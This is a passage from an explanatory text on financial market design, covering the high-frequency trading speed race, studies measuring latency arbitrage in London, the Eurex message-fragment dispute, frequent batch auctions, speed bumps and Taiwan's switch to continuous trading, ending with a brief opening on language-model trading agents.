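The bands also differ between linked markets. CME Group's *S&P 500 Price Limits* gives the E-mini an overnight limit of 7 percent, plus a separate breaker for sudden moves of 3.5 percent. In March 2020, the E-mini got stuck at its overnight limit, then 5 percent, while SPY kept trading. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a trading firm's case for better coordination, reports that the two prices came to differ by more than 2 percent and that trading volume across the related products fell by nearly 90 percent. If news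 now justified a 12 percent overnight fall, the E-mini would stop at 7 percent while SPY could keep falling, and arbitrageurs would again be unable to trade one against the other.

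## The race for speed between trading firms

Crashes are rare, but high-frequency trading firms race one another every trading day. They usually compete for the small profit from trading against an outdated offer, called a stale quote, before the firm that posted it can cancel it. Traders call this latency arbitrage. Each firm has good reason to pay for more speed, but when they all do, they lose much of the advantage they paid for.

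### Three milliseconds for $300 million

In 2010 the company Spread Networks finished a new fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York. Older cables followed railway lines and went around mountains. Spread Networks dug a nearly straight route, at an estimated cost of $300 million, and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. One industry observer said that firms trading in both cities had to use the new cable or they were "dead".

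*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013; published in a journal in 2015) opens with this story. By the time of the 2013 version, microwave links had made the cable obsolete by cutting the round trip to 10 milliseconds, then 9, then 8.5. A firm still using the cable received news from Chicago about two milliseconds after its rivals. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so little more time could be saved on this route.

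### A minute and a millisecond

The cable was worth building because the E-mini trades near Chicago and SPY trades near New York. Both follow the S&P 500, so their prices move almost perfectly together over a minute, but they hardly move together over a few milliseconds. Budish and colleagues measured the correlation between the two instruments' price changes, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For 2011, the median was 0.09 over ten milliseconds and 0.007 over one millisecond.

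Distance explains only part of this, because the correlation over one or four milliseconds stayed close to zero even after Budish and colleagues adjusted the clocks for travel time. Similar shares, such as those of the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's, showed the same pattern. Each asset has its own order book, and no exchange moves two order books at once. When one asset's price changes, somebody has to update the other's by trading or replacing a quote.

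On 9 August 2011, at 2:51:39.59 p.m. Eastern time, the E-mini jumped about 2.5 index points while the offers in SPY stayed where they were. Anyone who bought SPY and sold the E-mini at that moment was nearly certain to profit. Budish and colleagues counted about a thousand such opportunities a day, worth about $75 million a year in total, or roughly $300 each.

From 2005 to 2011, the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 for each E-mini contract. Competition usually shrinks a profit like this, but here it shortened only the time available to collect it. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. Faster firms took the money from slower ones, but the total available did not shrink.

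### Why a tie still has a loser

Budish and colleagues built a model to explain why the profit persists. It leaves out the usual risks of market making. All firms see a public signal, such as the E-mini's price, at the same moment, and the signal gives the exact value of the asset. Nobody has private information, and holding the asset costs nothing. With several firms competing, the bid-ask spread ought to fall to zero.

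An exchange handles messages one at a time. Suppose there are N equally fast firms and a share is worth $20.00. One firm acts as market maker and offers to sell at $20.01. Public news then raises the value to $20.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while each of the other N − 1 firms sends an order to buy at $20.01. The firms send all N messages at the same instant, but the exchange still has to process one of them first.

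If chance decides, the cancellation comes first with probability 1/N, so the market maker loses with probability (N − 1)/N. With ten firms, it loses nine times out of ten, although it saw the news as early as anyone and reacted as quickly. Each time it loses, it sells a share worth $20.10 for $20.01.

The market maker has to recover these losses from investors. Let

- *s* be the bid-ask spread, so an investor who buys pays *s*/2 more than the share is worth, and one who sells gets *s*/2 less
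- *I* be the number of investors who arrive each minute, each trading one share
- *M* be the number of times a minute that public news moves the share's value
- *J* be the size of such a move

A move smaller than *s*/2 starts no race, because the offer is still above the new value. After a larger move, the winner gains *J* − *s*/2 at the market maker's expense. The spread settles where

*I* × *s*/2 = *M* × Pr(*J* > *s*/2) × E(*J* − *s*/2 | *J* > *s*/2)

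Here Pr(*J* > *s*/2) is the chance that a move is large enough to start a race, and the last term is the average gain from winning one. The left side is what investors pay each minute through the spread, and the right side is the total prize in the races.

The number of firms, N, does not appear in this condition. In each race, a market maker loses the prize with probability (N − 1)/N and gives up the 1/N chance of winning that it would have had by racing against someone else's quote. The two add up to one whole prize per race, and a firm will act as market maker only if the spread brings in that much.

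If nine investors arrive each minute and public news moves the value by ten cents once a minute, then 9 × *s*/2 = 10 − *s*/2, where *s* is the spread in cents. Half the spread is therefore one cent, and the full spread is two cents. Investors pay nine cents a minute in total, which is also the prize.

| Firms (N) | Chance that the market maker loses a race | Spread | Each firm's income per minute |
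|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 cents | 4.5 cents |
| 5 | 80% | 2 cents | 1.8 cents |
| 10 | 90% | 2 cents | 0.9 cents |

More competition divides the prize among more firms, but investors pay the same.

### How investors come to pay for the cable

To take part in the race, each firm must also buy speed. Let *c* be what this costs a firm per minute. New firms join until the prize only just covers everyone's costs:

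*I* × *s*/2 = N × *c*

If *c*, the cost of each firm's equipment, is 0.9 cents a minute, ten firms join and together spend nine cents a minute, exactly what investors pay through the spread. If the equipment costs twice as much, only five firms join, but they still spend nine cents in total. In the model, investors therefore pay the full cost of the firms' cables and microwave towers.

The firms face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. They would do better if they could all agree not to buy speed, because ten equally slow firms would still win a tenth of the races each, and each would save 0.9 cents a minute. But a firm that alone broke the agreement would win every race and take in nine cents a minute instead of 0.9. Each firm therefore buys the equipment, and each still wins a tenth of the races but now pays for speed.

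Such an agreement would not help investors, because some firm would still win every race and the spread would stay at two cents. Budish and colleagues conclude that exchanges would have to change how they process orders, and propose frequent batch auctions.

The race also makes order books thinner. A market maker that offers two shares instead of one loses twice as much when it loses a race, but only some investors want the second share. If three of the nine do, the condition for that share becomes 3 × *s*/2 = 10 − *s*/2, so *s*/2 is 2.5 cents. An investor who buys two shares pays one cent above the true value for the first and 2.5 cents above it for the second. Large investors, such as pension funds, are affected most.

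Hayek defended the arbitrageur who carries news from one place to another. In the model, however, the market maker has the same news and is already trying to change its price, so an arbitrageur who trades before the price changes profits from acting first on news that everyone has.

The model cannot show how much the race adds to real spreads. Real market makers also lose money to better-informed traders and bear the risk of holding shares, and either of these costs would keep spreads above zero even if nobody raced.

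### Counting races in London

Researchers had to identify the races before they could measure their cost. An order book records trades and successful cancellations, but not the failed attempts of firms that lost a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) therefore uses the messages that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange, which include orders that arrived after someone else had taken the offer and cancellations that came too late.

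The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, used its legal powers to obtain the messages. There were about 2.2 billion of them, covering all shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London, over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The exchange timestamped each message when it reached the outer edge of the exchange's system, after which the sender could no longer speed it up.

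A race had to meet four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share at the same price and on the same side of the order book.
- At least one of them tried to trade. The others could try to trade or to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The second message arrived too soon to be a response to the first.

For the last condition, Aquilina and colleagues set a time limit by adding two delays. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 microseconds to react. A second order that arrived 100 microseconds after the first could not be a reaction to it, so both firms were probably responding to the same news. The limit varied with the exchange's actual delay but never exceeded 500 microseconds.

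| | FTSE 100 (the 100 largest companies) | FTSE 250 (the next 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537 | 70 |
| Share of trading volume in races | 22% | 17% |
| Average profit per race | £1.95 | £1.55 |

A FTSE 100 share has about one race a minute. Very few of these can be coincidences, because if messages of this kind arrived at random, two would land on the same side within 500 microseconds of each other only three or four times a day.

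The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because another passed through the exchange's systems more quickly. Races in an average FTSE 100 stock lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day and accounted for more than a fifth of the day's trading. Under a looser definition of a race, which allowed up to three milliseconds between messages, that proportion rose to 44 percent.

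Six firms won 82 percent of the races. One of the six was also the first loser in about 85 percent of races, as one would expect if the fastest firms are so evenly matched that luck often decides the winner. Firms outside this group rarely won, but they had posted 58 percent of the offers that racers took.

Firms cancelling their own quotes won only about 10 percent of races. The average race had 3.3 participants, so if all were equally fast and one of them owned the quote, the owner should have won about 30 percent. Aquilina and colleagues explain the gap by extending the model to include slower firms that also post quotes. A slow market maker loses every race but still breaks even with the same two-cent spread. In the example, it earns nine cents a minute from investors and loses nine to the racers.

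### Half a basis point

The average race in a FTSE 100 share was worth about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest step by which the share's price can change. Aquilina and colleagues calculated this by comparing the price in the race with the midpoint between the best bid and ask ten seconds later. After one second, about 20 percent of races showed a loss for the winner. Latency arbitrage is therefore less certain than its name suggests, but a firm that wins hundreds of races a day can rely on the average profit.

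Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 42 pence for every £10,000 of shares traded. As a share of trading outside races, they came to 0.53 basis points. That is about 17 percent of the effective spread investors paid, which was slightly over 3 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that a market design without latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 percent.

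"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that winning these races is worth about £60 million a year in British shares and $5 billion in shares worldwide. The worldwide figure in effect assumes that race profits are the same share of trading value everywhere as in London, and applies that rate to roughly $120 trillion of trading. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under stricter and looser definitions of a race. Shares in other countries trade under different rules and at different speeds, so nine weeks of London data are a narrow basis for a global estimate. But the estimate leaves out futures, government bonds, currencies and options, where firms also race.

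The wasted part of the $5 billion is what firms spend on cables, chips and engineers who could have done something else. The London messages do not show how much that is. In the model, firms keep joining until they spend the whole prize on speed. But if six firms win most races and newcomers cannot easily catch up, those firms may keep some of the money as profit, which moves wealth from investors to traders without using anything up. Exchanges also take a share. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, puts the fees that US share exchanges charge for fast connections and similar technology at more than $1 billion a year.

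### Is it worth worrying about?

The writer Michael Lewis declared in 2014 that the market was "rigged", while the head of an HFT lobby group called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Aquilina and colleagues see some truth in both views. Someone who trades £10,000 of shares a year loses less than the price of a stamp to latency arbitrage, while a fund that trades £10 billion loses £420,000. A few firms collect these small shares of everyone's trading. Budish thinks the race persists partly because no ordinary investor loses enough to campaign against it, while the winners gain enough to defend it.

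Defenders of HFTs point out that trading has become much cheaper since computers replaced dealers. Budish and colleagues do not dispute this, but they compare today's spreads with what they would be without latency arbitrage, rather than with those of the 1980s. According to research that Aquilina and colleagues cite, most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before Spread Networks had dug its cable. But Haldane's figures for the largest British shares show spreads still falling steeply after 2004, so the later rounds of the race may have brought some benefit too.

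Speed can also make prices more accurate. Brogaard and colleagues found that HFTs' immediate orders helped to correct pricing errors. Firms use the same kind of order to hit stale quotes, and the winner of a race does move the price in the right direction. But if the winner of a typical London race had stayed away, the next firm would have done the same 46 microseconds later, so the winner gains the whole prize for correcting the price only that much sooner.

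This argument is weaker for large improvements in speed. A market where prices in Chicago and New York agree after a tenth of a second is more useful than one where they agree after a minute, and nobody would have built the links without expecting to profit from them. But by 2011, firms had cut the median delay between the E-mini and SPY from 97 milliseconds to 7, and few if any decisions outside trading seem to depend on the remaining 7. Companies publish their earnings only about once a quarter, as Budish notes, and usually when the market is closed.

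Budish co-wrote both studies and has argued for batch auctions since 2013, so he is not neutral. But Aquilina and O'Neill worked for financial regulators, and the code used to find the races is public, so other researchers can repeat the analysis on another exchange.

### From milliseconds to nanoseconds

Spread Networks saved its customers three milliseconds. At Eurex, firms begin sending orders before they have read the news, and the dispute over this practice concerns about three nanoseconds, a millionth of that time.

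When futures on the Euro Stoxx index of European shares rise, futures on Germany's DAX index tend to follow. The first firm to buy DAX futures can sell them a moment later at a profit. Firms on the Eurex exchange may start such an order early, but their messages must be complete and valid, and they may send no more than 30,000 a second.

According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*, the French trading firm Mosaic Finance alleges that some rivals went much further, sending millions of message fragments a second over three dedicated lines. Mosaic says the fragments did not count towards the limit because they contained only the opening of a message.

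The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the saving was about 3.2 nanoseconds. Slashdot's summary of the report, *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding Over a Way To Save 3.2 Billionths of a Second*, adds that Mosaic accuses the firms of making hundreds of millions of dollars. Global Trading saw laboratory tests by Mosaic that suggested a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds, in which light travels about two metres. In the tests, this made a firm four times as likely to reach the matching engine first. Mosaic estimated the cost to other traders at up to €100 million.

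Mondo Visione's *Mosaic Finance vs. Eurex* (2025) reports that Mosaic complained to the German and European market regulators. Eurex replied that reviews of its systems had found no such flaw. Mosaic has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the firms it accuses and says the practice brought it close to insolvency. Its figures for those firms' profits remain allegations.

Eurex's own figures show firms competing over nanoseconds, so the evidence for the race itself depends less on Mosaic's word. Eurex changed its rules in April 2026, and Celent cites the network company Pico as saying that CME, Cboe and many other exchanges have also made rules against corrupted or partial messages in recent years. Exchanges have to keep writing such rules because a firm that is three nanoseconds ahead wins as much from a stale quote as one that is three milliseconds ahead. Mosaic's founder did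 not object to an arms race, provided that everyone used "legal weapons".

### Does the race cause crashes?

Latency arbitrage costs investors a little every minute of the trading day, whether markets are calm or disorderly. The London data include 24 August 2015, when trading in US ETFs became disorderly, but even on the most profitable day in the sample, racing firms earned only about twice the daily average (£272,000 against £132,000).

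The best argument for a link is that market makers offer less when they fear losing races, which leaves order books thin. Budish and colleagues suggest that markets without such races would therefore have fewer brief price spikes, and they made the same case in a letter to the CFTC. In their 2013 paper, they describe their points about stability as less formal than the main analysis, and they did not test them.

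Their model also suggests how the race could make a volatile market worse. Suppose public news moves the share's value ten times a minute instead of once, while the number of investors stays the same. The condition becomes 9 × *s*/2 = 10 × (10 − *s*/2), and the spread widens from 2 cents to about 10.5. Market makers would therefore pull back when prices are jumping, as they did in the Treasury market in 2014. But they have other reasons to pull back when volatility rises, and nobody has separated the effects. In London, trading volume by itself explained about 81 percent of the variation in daily race profits, and volatility added little, though daily totals could obscure a few minutes when it mattered more.

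The race for speed cannot account for much of the loss of depth in either crash unless its effect grows enormously under stress. If latency arbitrage accounts for 17 percent of the cost of trading, it may well leave order books somewhat thinner than they would otherwise be. But depth was about 80 percent below normal in the Treasury crash, and on 6 May 2010 the buying side of the E-mini's order book lost more than 99 percent of its morning value.

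Races also send bursts of messages to the exchange, which processes them one by one. Budish lists 6 May 2010 and 15 October 2014 as days when exchange computers fell behind. Such delays link racing to crashes more directly than thin order books do, because old prices and slow cancellations make traders withdraw. It is still hard to tell cause from effect, because any sudden price move produces many messages, including from traders who are not racing for stale quotes.

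Budish and colleagues share the worry that firms in a race will skimp on safety checks, and such skimping might matter too. But Knight Capital's failure is a poor example of this, because neither the old code on its server nor the missing review saved the firm any time in a race.

The price gap between the E-mini and SPY on 6 May 2010 suggests that the crash was a different kind of failure. On an ordinary day in 2011, firms competed for a median gain of $4 a contract that disappeared within 7 milliseconds. During the crash, at least $250 a contract was available for about three minutes. If Aldrich and colleagues are right about position limits, the firms were fast enough to take it but lacked the capital.

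## Frequent batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to end the race for speed by using frequent batch auctions. An exchange would divide the trading day into short intervals, such as a tenth of a second, and execute each interval's orders together at one price instead of processing messages one at a time. Other reformers would keep continuous trading but add a speed bump, a short deliberate delay to some or all orders.

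### How one auction works

During an interval, traders can send, change or withdraw orders, and nobody else sees them until it ends. Suppose the exchange then has these six orders:

| Order | Side | Price limit | Shares | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buy | $20.03 | 500 | This interval |
| B | Buy | $20.00 | 200 | This interval |
| C | Sell | $19.99 | 100 | This interval |
| D | Sell | $20.01 | 200 | Earlier interval |
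| E | Sell | $20.01 | 300 | This interval |
| F | Sell | $20.01 | 100 | This interval |

As in the reopening auction after a trading pause, the exchange adds up demand and supply at each price:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $20.02 | 500 | 700 |
| $20.01 | 500 | 700 |
| $20.00 | 700 | 100 |
| $19.99 | 700 | 100 |

Supply overtakes demand at $20.01, so 500 shares trade at that price. Buyer A pays $20.01 despite being willing to pay $20.03, and seller C receives $20.01 instead of $19.99.

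C supplies the first 100 shares. A needs 400 more, but D, E and F together offer 600 at $20.01. D sells all 200 of its shares first because its order was already waiting from an earlier interval. E and F share the other 200 in proportion to the size of their orders, so E sells 150 and F sells 50, regardless of which order arrived first. Any unfilled part of an order carries over to the next auction unless the trader withdraws it. The exchange then publishes the price, the quantity traded, and total supply and demand at each price.

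If supply equals demand over a range of prices, the exchange picks the midpoint. Often the highest bid is below the lowest ask, so nothing trades. Budish and colleagues checked a few days in 2011 and found that even SPY had no trades in 14 percent of seconds.

### Replaying the race

In the earlier example, a market maker was offering shares at $20.01 when public news raised their value to $20.10. In a continuous market with ten equally fast firms, it lost the race to cancel its offer nine times out of ten. In a batch auction, its cancellation only has to arrive before the interval ends.

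A faster rival benefits only if the news comes so late that the rival can still react in time and the market maker cannot. If news is equally likely at any moment, the chance of this is the rival's speed advantage divided by the length of the interval:

| Speed advantage | Chance that it matters in a tenth of a second |
|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 1 in 100,000 |
| 46 microseconds, the median winning margin in London | About 1 in 2,200 |
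| 1 millisecond | 1 in 100 |

Even when the market maker is too late, the auction offers some protection. Suppose 100 shares are still on sale at $20.01, and two fast firms each want to buy all of them. If both bid $20.05, they split the shares, but either could get all 100 by bidding $20.06. Each therefore has reason to keep raising its bid up to $20.10. The auction price is then $20.10, and the market maker loses nothing. Budish (2016) describes this in *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate* as competition on speed becoming competition on price. In the model from the previous section, the two-cent spread disappears because it only covered the losses from these races.

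This protection fails if only one fast firm reaches the auction with the news, because that firm can then buy at $20.01 with nobody bidding against it. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2021) shows that this becomes more likely as auctions become more frequent, so intervals of a few microseconds would bring back part of the problem.

Crypto trading shows that dividing time into intervals does not stop traders from competing to go first without a common price. The Ethereum blockchain groups transactions into blocks several seconds apart but executes those in each block one after another, so traders pay to have theirs placed first. CoW Swap, a trading service on Ethereum, collects orders into batches and settles each batch at uniform prices, so position within a batch has no value. Because blockchains are so slow, however, this is weak evidence about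 share auctions held ten times a second.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange held auctions every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. This is the nearest thing to a real-world test of the proposal, though the change went in the opposite direction. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, studied the shares of the exchange's 100 largest companies.

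The coronavirus was disrupting markets at the same time, so they paired each Taiwanese share with a Korean one of similar company size, trading volume and volatility, and measured how much more the Taiwanese shares changed. They mainly compared November 2019 through January 2020 with May through July 2020, which left out the most turbulent months.

They measured trading costs by the effective spread, which is twice the gap between a trade's price and the midpoint of the best bid and ask. One part of this cost, the price impact, reflects how far the midpoint moves against the market maker in the 15 seconds after the trade. The rest, the realized spread, covers the market maker's other costs and profit. If auctions protect stale quotes, price impact should rise when the auctions end.

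Price impact rose by 36.4 percent relative to Korea. The realized spread fell by 10.9 percent, perhaps because market makers could now adjust their holdings at any moment. Overall, effective spreads rose by 5.1 percent. Price impact rose most in the most heavily traded third of shares. In the least traded third, the two effects cancelled out, and investors paid about the same as before.

The finding about price impact is more secure than the one about total cost. Price impact rose by an estimated 1.7 basis points or so and the realized spread fell by about 1.9, which together would make trading slightly cheaper. However, the estimate for the effective spread shows a rise of about 1.1 basis points. Indriawan and colleagues estimated each figure separately, so they need not add up, but the discrepancy is as large as the estimated rise in the effective spread.

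Latency arbitrage may also explain only part of the rise in price impact, and some of the rise could come from traders with better information. Taiwan taxes share sales at 30 basis points, or 15 for market making. In London, racing firms earned only about 2 basis points on what they traded in races, so races like those would lose money in Taiwan after tax. However, spreads were much wider in Taiwan, and stale quotes there may have been worth more.

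Citadel Securities, a large market-making firm, drew the opposite conclusion in *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022). One of its executives, Matthew Steinert (2022), in *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?*, gives the main figures:

| Change after auctions ended | Indriawan and colleagues | Steinert |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Matched Korean shares | Hong Kong's exchange |
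| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |
| Spreads | Effective spreads up 5.1% | About 8% narrower in the most traded shares |
| Depth | Down 3.4% at the best prices | More than doubled over five price levels |
| Volatility | Daily price range up 5.4% | Two-minute volatility down 18% |

Some of these results are compatible, since depth could shrink at the best price and grow behind it, and prices could move less from minute to minute but further over a day. The results for spreads are harder to reconcile. Indriawan and colleagues matched individual shares and left out the worst of the pandemic, while Steinert compared whole exchanges and, for volatility, a full year on either side of the switch. Citadel Securities also has an interest in continuous trading. Another academic study of the switch, by Roberto Riccò and Kai Wang, likewise found that spreads were lower under the auctions.

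Taiwan's auctions closely resembled the proposed design, and the exchange published similar information after each one. But the auctions were held every five seconds rather than every tenth of a second, and there was little trading elsewhere to coordinate with. Taiwan also introduced market orders and other new order types at the same time as continuous trading, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market*.

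Five seconds may not have been the best interval. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market improved overall as Taiwan's stock exchange cut the auction interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. The Taiwanese evidence doesn't show whether a tenth of a second would have been better still.

### Auctions beside continuous markets in Europe

Several European trading venues hold periodic auctions while other venues trade the same shares continuously. Estimates of the auctions' size conflict. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) cites the European markets regulator for an estimate of about 1.5 percent of trading volume in January 2019. *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* (Jagannathan, 2019) gives 22 percent for a month in the summer of 2018, based on data from Cboe, an exchange operator that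 runs the largest of these auctions. The figures are only months apart, so they probably measure different things, and the regulator's is the safer guide to the whole market.

Gbenga Ibikunle and Zeyu Zhang studied UK-listed shares and found that more trading moved into periodic auctions when latency arbitrage increased. They think slower traders go there for safety. This suggests that some investors value the protection. But many of the auctions keep their prices within the best bid and offer on the continuous markets. These auctions depend on continuous trading to find the price, so they are not evidence of what would happen if continuous trading disappeared.

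In 2021 Cboe won SEC approval to run similar auctions on one of its smaller US exchanges, alongside the existing order book.

### Speed bumps

IEX, a US share exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, but its own computer receives other exchanges' prices without that delay. Some hidden orders on IEX follow the midpoint between the best bid and ask across all exchanges. When the midpoint rises, the computer reprices these orders before a fast buyer can buy at the old price. The delay on incoming orders would not change which firm wins a race by itself, because it slows every firm equally.

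Budish accepted that this stops latency arbitrage against such orders, but objected that they rely on prices discovered elsewhere. Someone still has to post the visible offers from which IEX calculates the midpoint, and the delay alone does not protect those offers.

A different kind of speed bump delays only orders that would trade immediately, so the owner of a waiting offer can cancel it first. With a four-millisecond delay, the market maker in the example could cancel its $20.01 offer even if its rivals were a millisecond faster.

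The same head start can hurt investors. Suppose a pension fund sends orders to several exchanges at once to buy 2,000 shares. A market maker sees the first purchases elsewhere and cancels its own offer while the fund's order is still waiting behind the speed bump, so the fund can't buy shares it had seen on offer. In 2020 the SEC rejected Cboe's plan for such a delay on its EDGA exchange, ruling that Cboe had not shown the plan would avoid unfair discrimination between traders.

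With both kinds of speed bump, the exchange still processes orders one at a time. If a market maker fails to cancel in time, the first buyer to arrive gets the stale price, whereas in an auction the buyers would have to outbid one another. Budish is more critical of rules that would make traders keep offers open for a minimum time, since an offer that its owner cannot cancel is even easier to pick off.

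### How long should an interval be?

The interval between batch auctions has to be long compared with the differences in speed between firms, but investors have to wait for it to end. In 2014 Budish and colleagues considered half a second more than long enough.

Du and Zhu (2016), in *What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?*, calculate how often investors should be able to trade, leaving aside the cost of the speed race. More frequent auctions let investors react to news sooner. But an investor who can trade again in a moment has less reason to put much of a large order into any one auction, where it would move the price. Shares then pass more slowly to the people who value them most.

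If all traders start out alike and news arrives on a fixed schedule, the best plan in the model is one auction for each piece of news. If news arrives at random, the market needs more auctions than

(*n*α/2 − 1/3) × μ per minute

where *n* is the number of traders and μ is the average number of pieces of news per minute. The factor α lies between 0 and 1, and is lower when traders have more reason to fear that others know something they do not. With α at 0.8 and one piece of news a minute, a market with 10 traders needs an auction at least every 16 seconds or so. With 100 traders, it needs one at least every 1.5 seconds.

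Du and Zhu then estimated the best auction frequency for real markets. Their estimates ranged from a few to a few thousand auctions a second for the E-mini, three other large futures contracts and the upper half of a sample of 146 US stocks. For small companies' shares, they estimated one auction every few seconds or minutes. They caution that only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

Other estimates of the ideal interval are longer. Gerig (2015), in *Too Fast or Too Slow?*, puts it at 0.2 to 0.9 seconds for a typical US stock, and the Oxford Martin School's *Are ultra-fast markets harmful?* gives 1 to 3 seconds for the largest stocks. A tenth of a second fits Du and Zhu's range for large stocks but is shorter than both of these estimates. A single interval for every security would be hard to justify.

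### Informed traders, scattered exchanges and lost income

Auctions may make trading more expensive when some investors have private information. In a continuous market, a market maker sees each purchase before pricing the next, but in an auction it must set all its prices before it knows how many buyers there are.

An example adapted from Eibelshäuser and Smetak shows why this matters. Suppose one buyer signals that a share is worth $20.01, two buyers signal that it is worth $20.02, and both cases are equally likely. A market maker with two shares to sell could break even by asking $20.01 for the first and $20.02 for the second. If it instead asks $20.015 for the first, it gains half a cent when one buyer comes and still sells both shares at $20.02 when two come.

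A rival would normally undercut the market maker, but here undercutting loses money on average, so the market maker keeps its extra profit. Suppose a rival offers one share at $20.012. If there is one buyer, the rival gains 0.2 cents. If there are two, it sells a share worth $20.02 at the auction price of $20.015 and loses half a cent.

Eibelshäuser and Smetak find that this can cost investors more than latency arbitrage does, especially when trading is busy and private information is common. They propose letting traders make their orders depend on how far demand exceeds supply in the auction. In their model, that would remove the extra profit, though it would make the auctions more complicated.

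The large number of US exchanges complicates batch auctions. If an auction on one exchange set a price of $20.03 while another exchange displayed an offer at $20.01, the 2005 rule that protects the best displayed prices would forbid the trade. Budish and colleagues suggest buying the cheaper shares elsewhere and adding them to the auction's supply. In 2014, a round-trip message between the main share exchanges in New Jersey took about half a millisecond, so an interval of a tenth of a second between auctions leaves enough time to do this. The SEC's 2026 proposal to drop the rule would remove the legal obstacle.

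Auctions in linked markets would be harder to coordinate. If auctions in SPY and the E-mini ended at different moments, traders could use the result of the first to trade in the second. Budish and colleagues would like auctions around the world to run at the same time, with every trader knowing the results of all the previous ones. Light needs up to 0.135 seconds to carry those results, so an interval of a tenth of a second would be too short.

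Exchanges earn money from the race for speed that auctions would end. Budish calculated that BATS got more than 60 percent of its income in 2011 from selling fast data and colocation. Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim argue that exchanges therefore have little incentive to change the design. The figures from Taiwan suggest that continuous trading also brings more volume, and exchanges charge fees on that volume.

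Lost income better explains why established exchanges are reluctant to adopt auctions than why no newcomer has used auctions to win their customers. Budish's other reasons better explain the lack of a successful newcomer. US rules are written for continuous trading, and a new exchange has to attract market makers, brokers and investors all at once. Jagannathan is less sure, and suspects that academic models of auctions may be missing something about how people actually trade.

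### Would batching prevent flash crashes?

Budish and colleagues argued to the CFTC that deeper order books should mean fewer small flash crashes. Evidence from Taiwan slightly supports this. Depth fell when the auctions there ended, but by only 3.4 percent, which was barely distinguishable from chance and tiny compared with the losses of depth in 2010 and 2014.

Auctions would do more for the exchanges' computers. According to Budish, messages waited up to 65 milliseconds at an exchange with up-to-date equipment on 15 October 2014. He and his colleagues simulated auctions with message traffic like that of the 2010 crash, and an ordinary laptop worked out each result in under 10 milliseconds. Traders would have less reason to withdraw because of late data. They could also run more safety checks, since a program that takes an extra millisecond to check an order would rarely lose anything.

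A large order can still make the price plunge. Suppose buyers are waiting for 100 shares each at $20.00, $19.90 and $19.80, and someone sells 250 at any price. In a continuous market, only the last 50 shares sell at $19.80, but in an auction all 250 do. Nobody else can see the order until the auction is over, so other buyers don't know they are needed. A trading pause is public, so it alerts them.

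Jagannathan's evidence suggests that auctions soften crashes only if the intervals are much longer. He took the orders for one large Indian company's shares from April to June 2006, a period with two sudden crashes, and worked out what would have happened if the exchange had matched the same orders in auctions. With an auction every second, average prices from minute to minute were almost unchanged, even in the worse crash. With an auction every minute, the swings shrank:

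| Day | Highest price above lowest, actual trading | With one-minute auctions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2006 | 17% | 13% |
| 22 May 2006 | 30% | 14% |

Longer intervals help because investors can trade directly with each other instead of through a short-term trader. Trading volume fell by about 20 percent, and more unfilled orders remained in the book to absorb the next shock. But the calculation covers only two crashes in one stock, and it assumes that traders would have sent the same orders under different rules.

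Auctions also limit how quickly programs can react to one another, because they learn a new price only once per interval. Suppose programs make a one-cent pricing error half as large again after each auction. After ten auctions, it has reached 58 cents:

| Interval | Time for the error to reach 58 cents |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a second | 1 second |
| Five seconds, as in Taiwan | 50 seconds |
| One minute | 10 minutes |

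Auctions held every tenth of a second would not have given people time to judge whether prices were real, which took minutes on 6 May 2010. The mutual fund's selling program ran for about 20 minutes that day, long enough for 12,000 such auctions. Nothing in the design would have stopped the program as the price fell or supplied the missing long-term buyers.

Auctions a minute apart would give people some time to think, but Du and Zhu recommend at least a few auctions every second for contracts such as the E-mini. A one-minute interval would also delay every trade on calm days to protect investors on a few bad ones, whereas a trading pause delays trades only after prices have moved sharply.

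## Trading agents built on language models

Batch auctions and speed bumps slow down programs that compete over microseconds. A newer kind of trading program, built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take minutes to make a single decision. It receives prices, news and its own holdings as text and writes an order in reply. Such slow traders could still cause harm, because speed was not the only danger in 2010.

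### How widely agents trade

Small investors already use trading agents built on language models. Robinhood, a US broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Professional firms have been more careful. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

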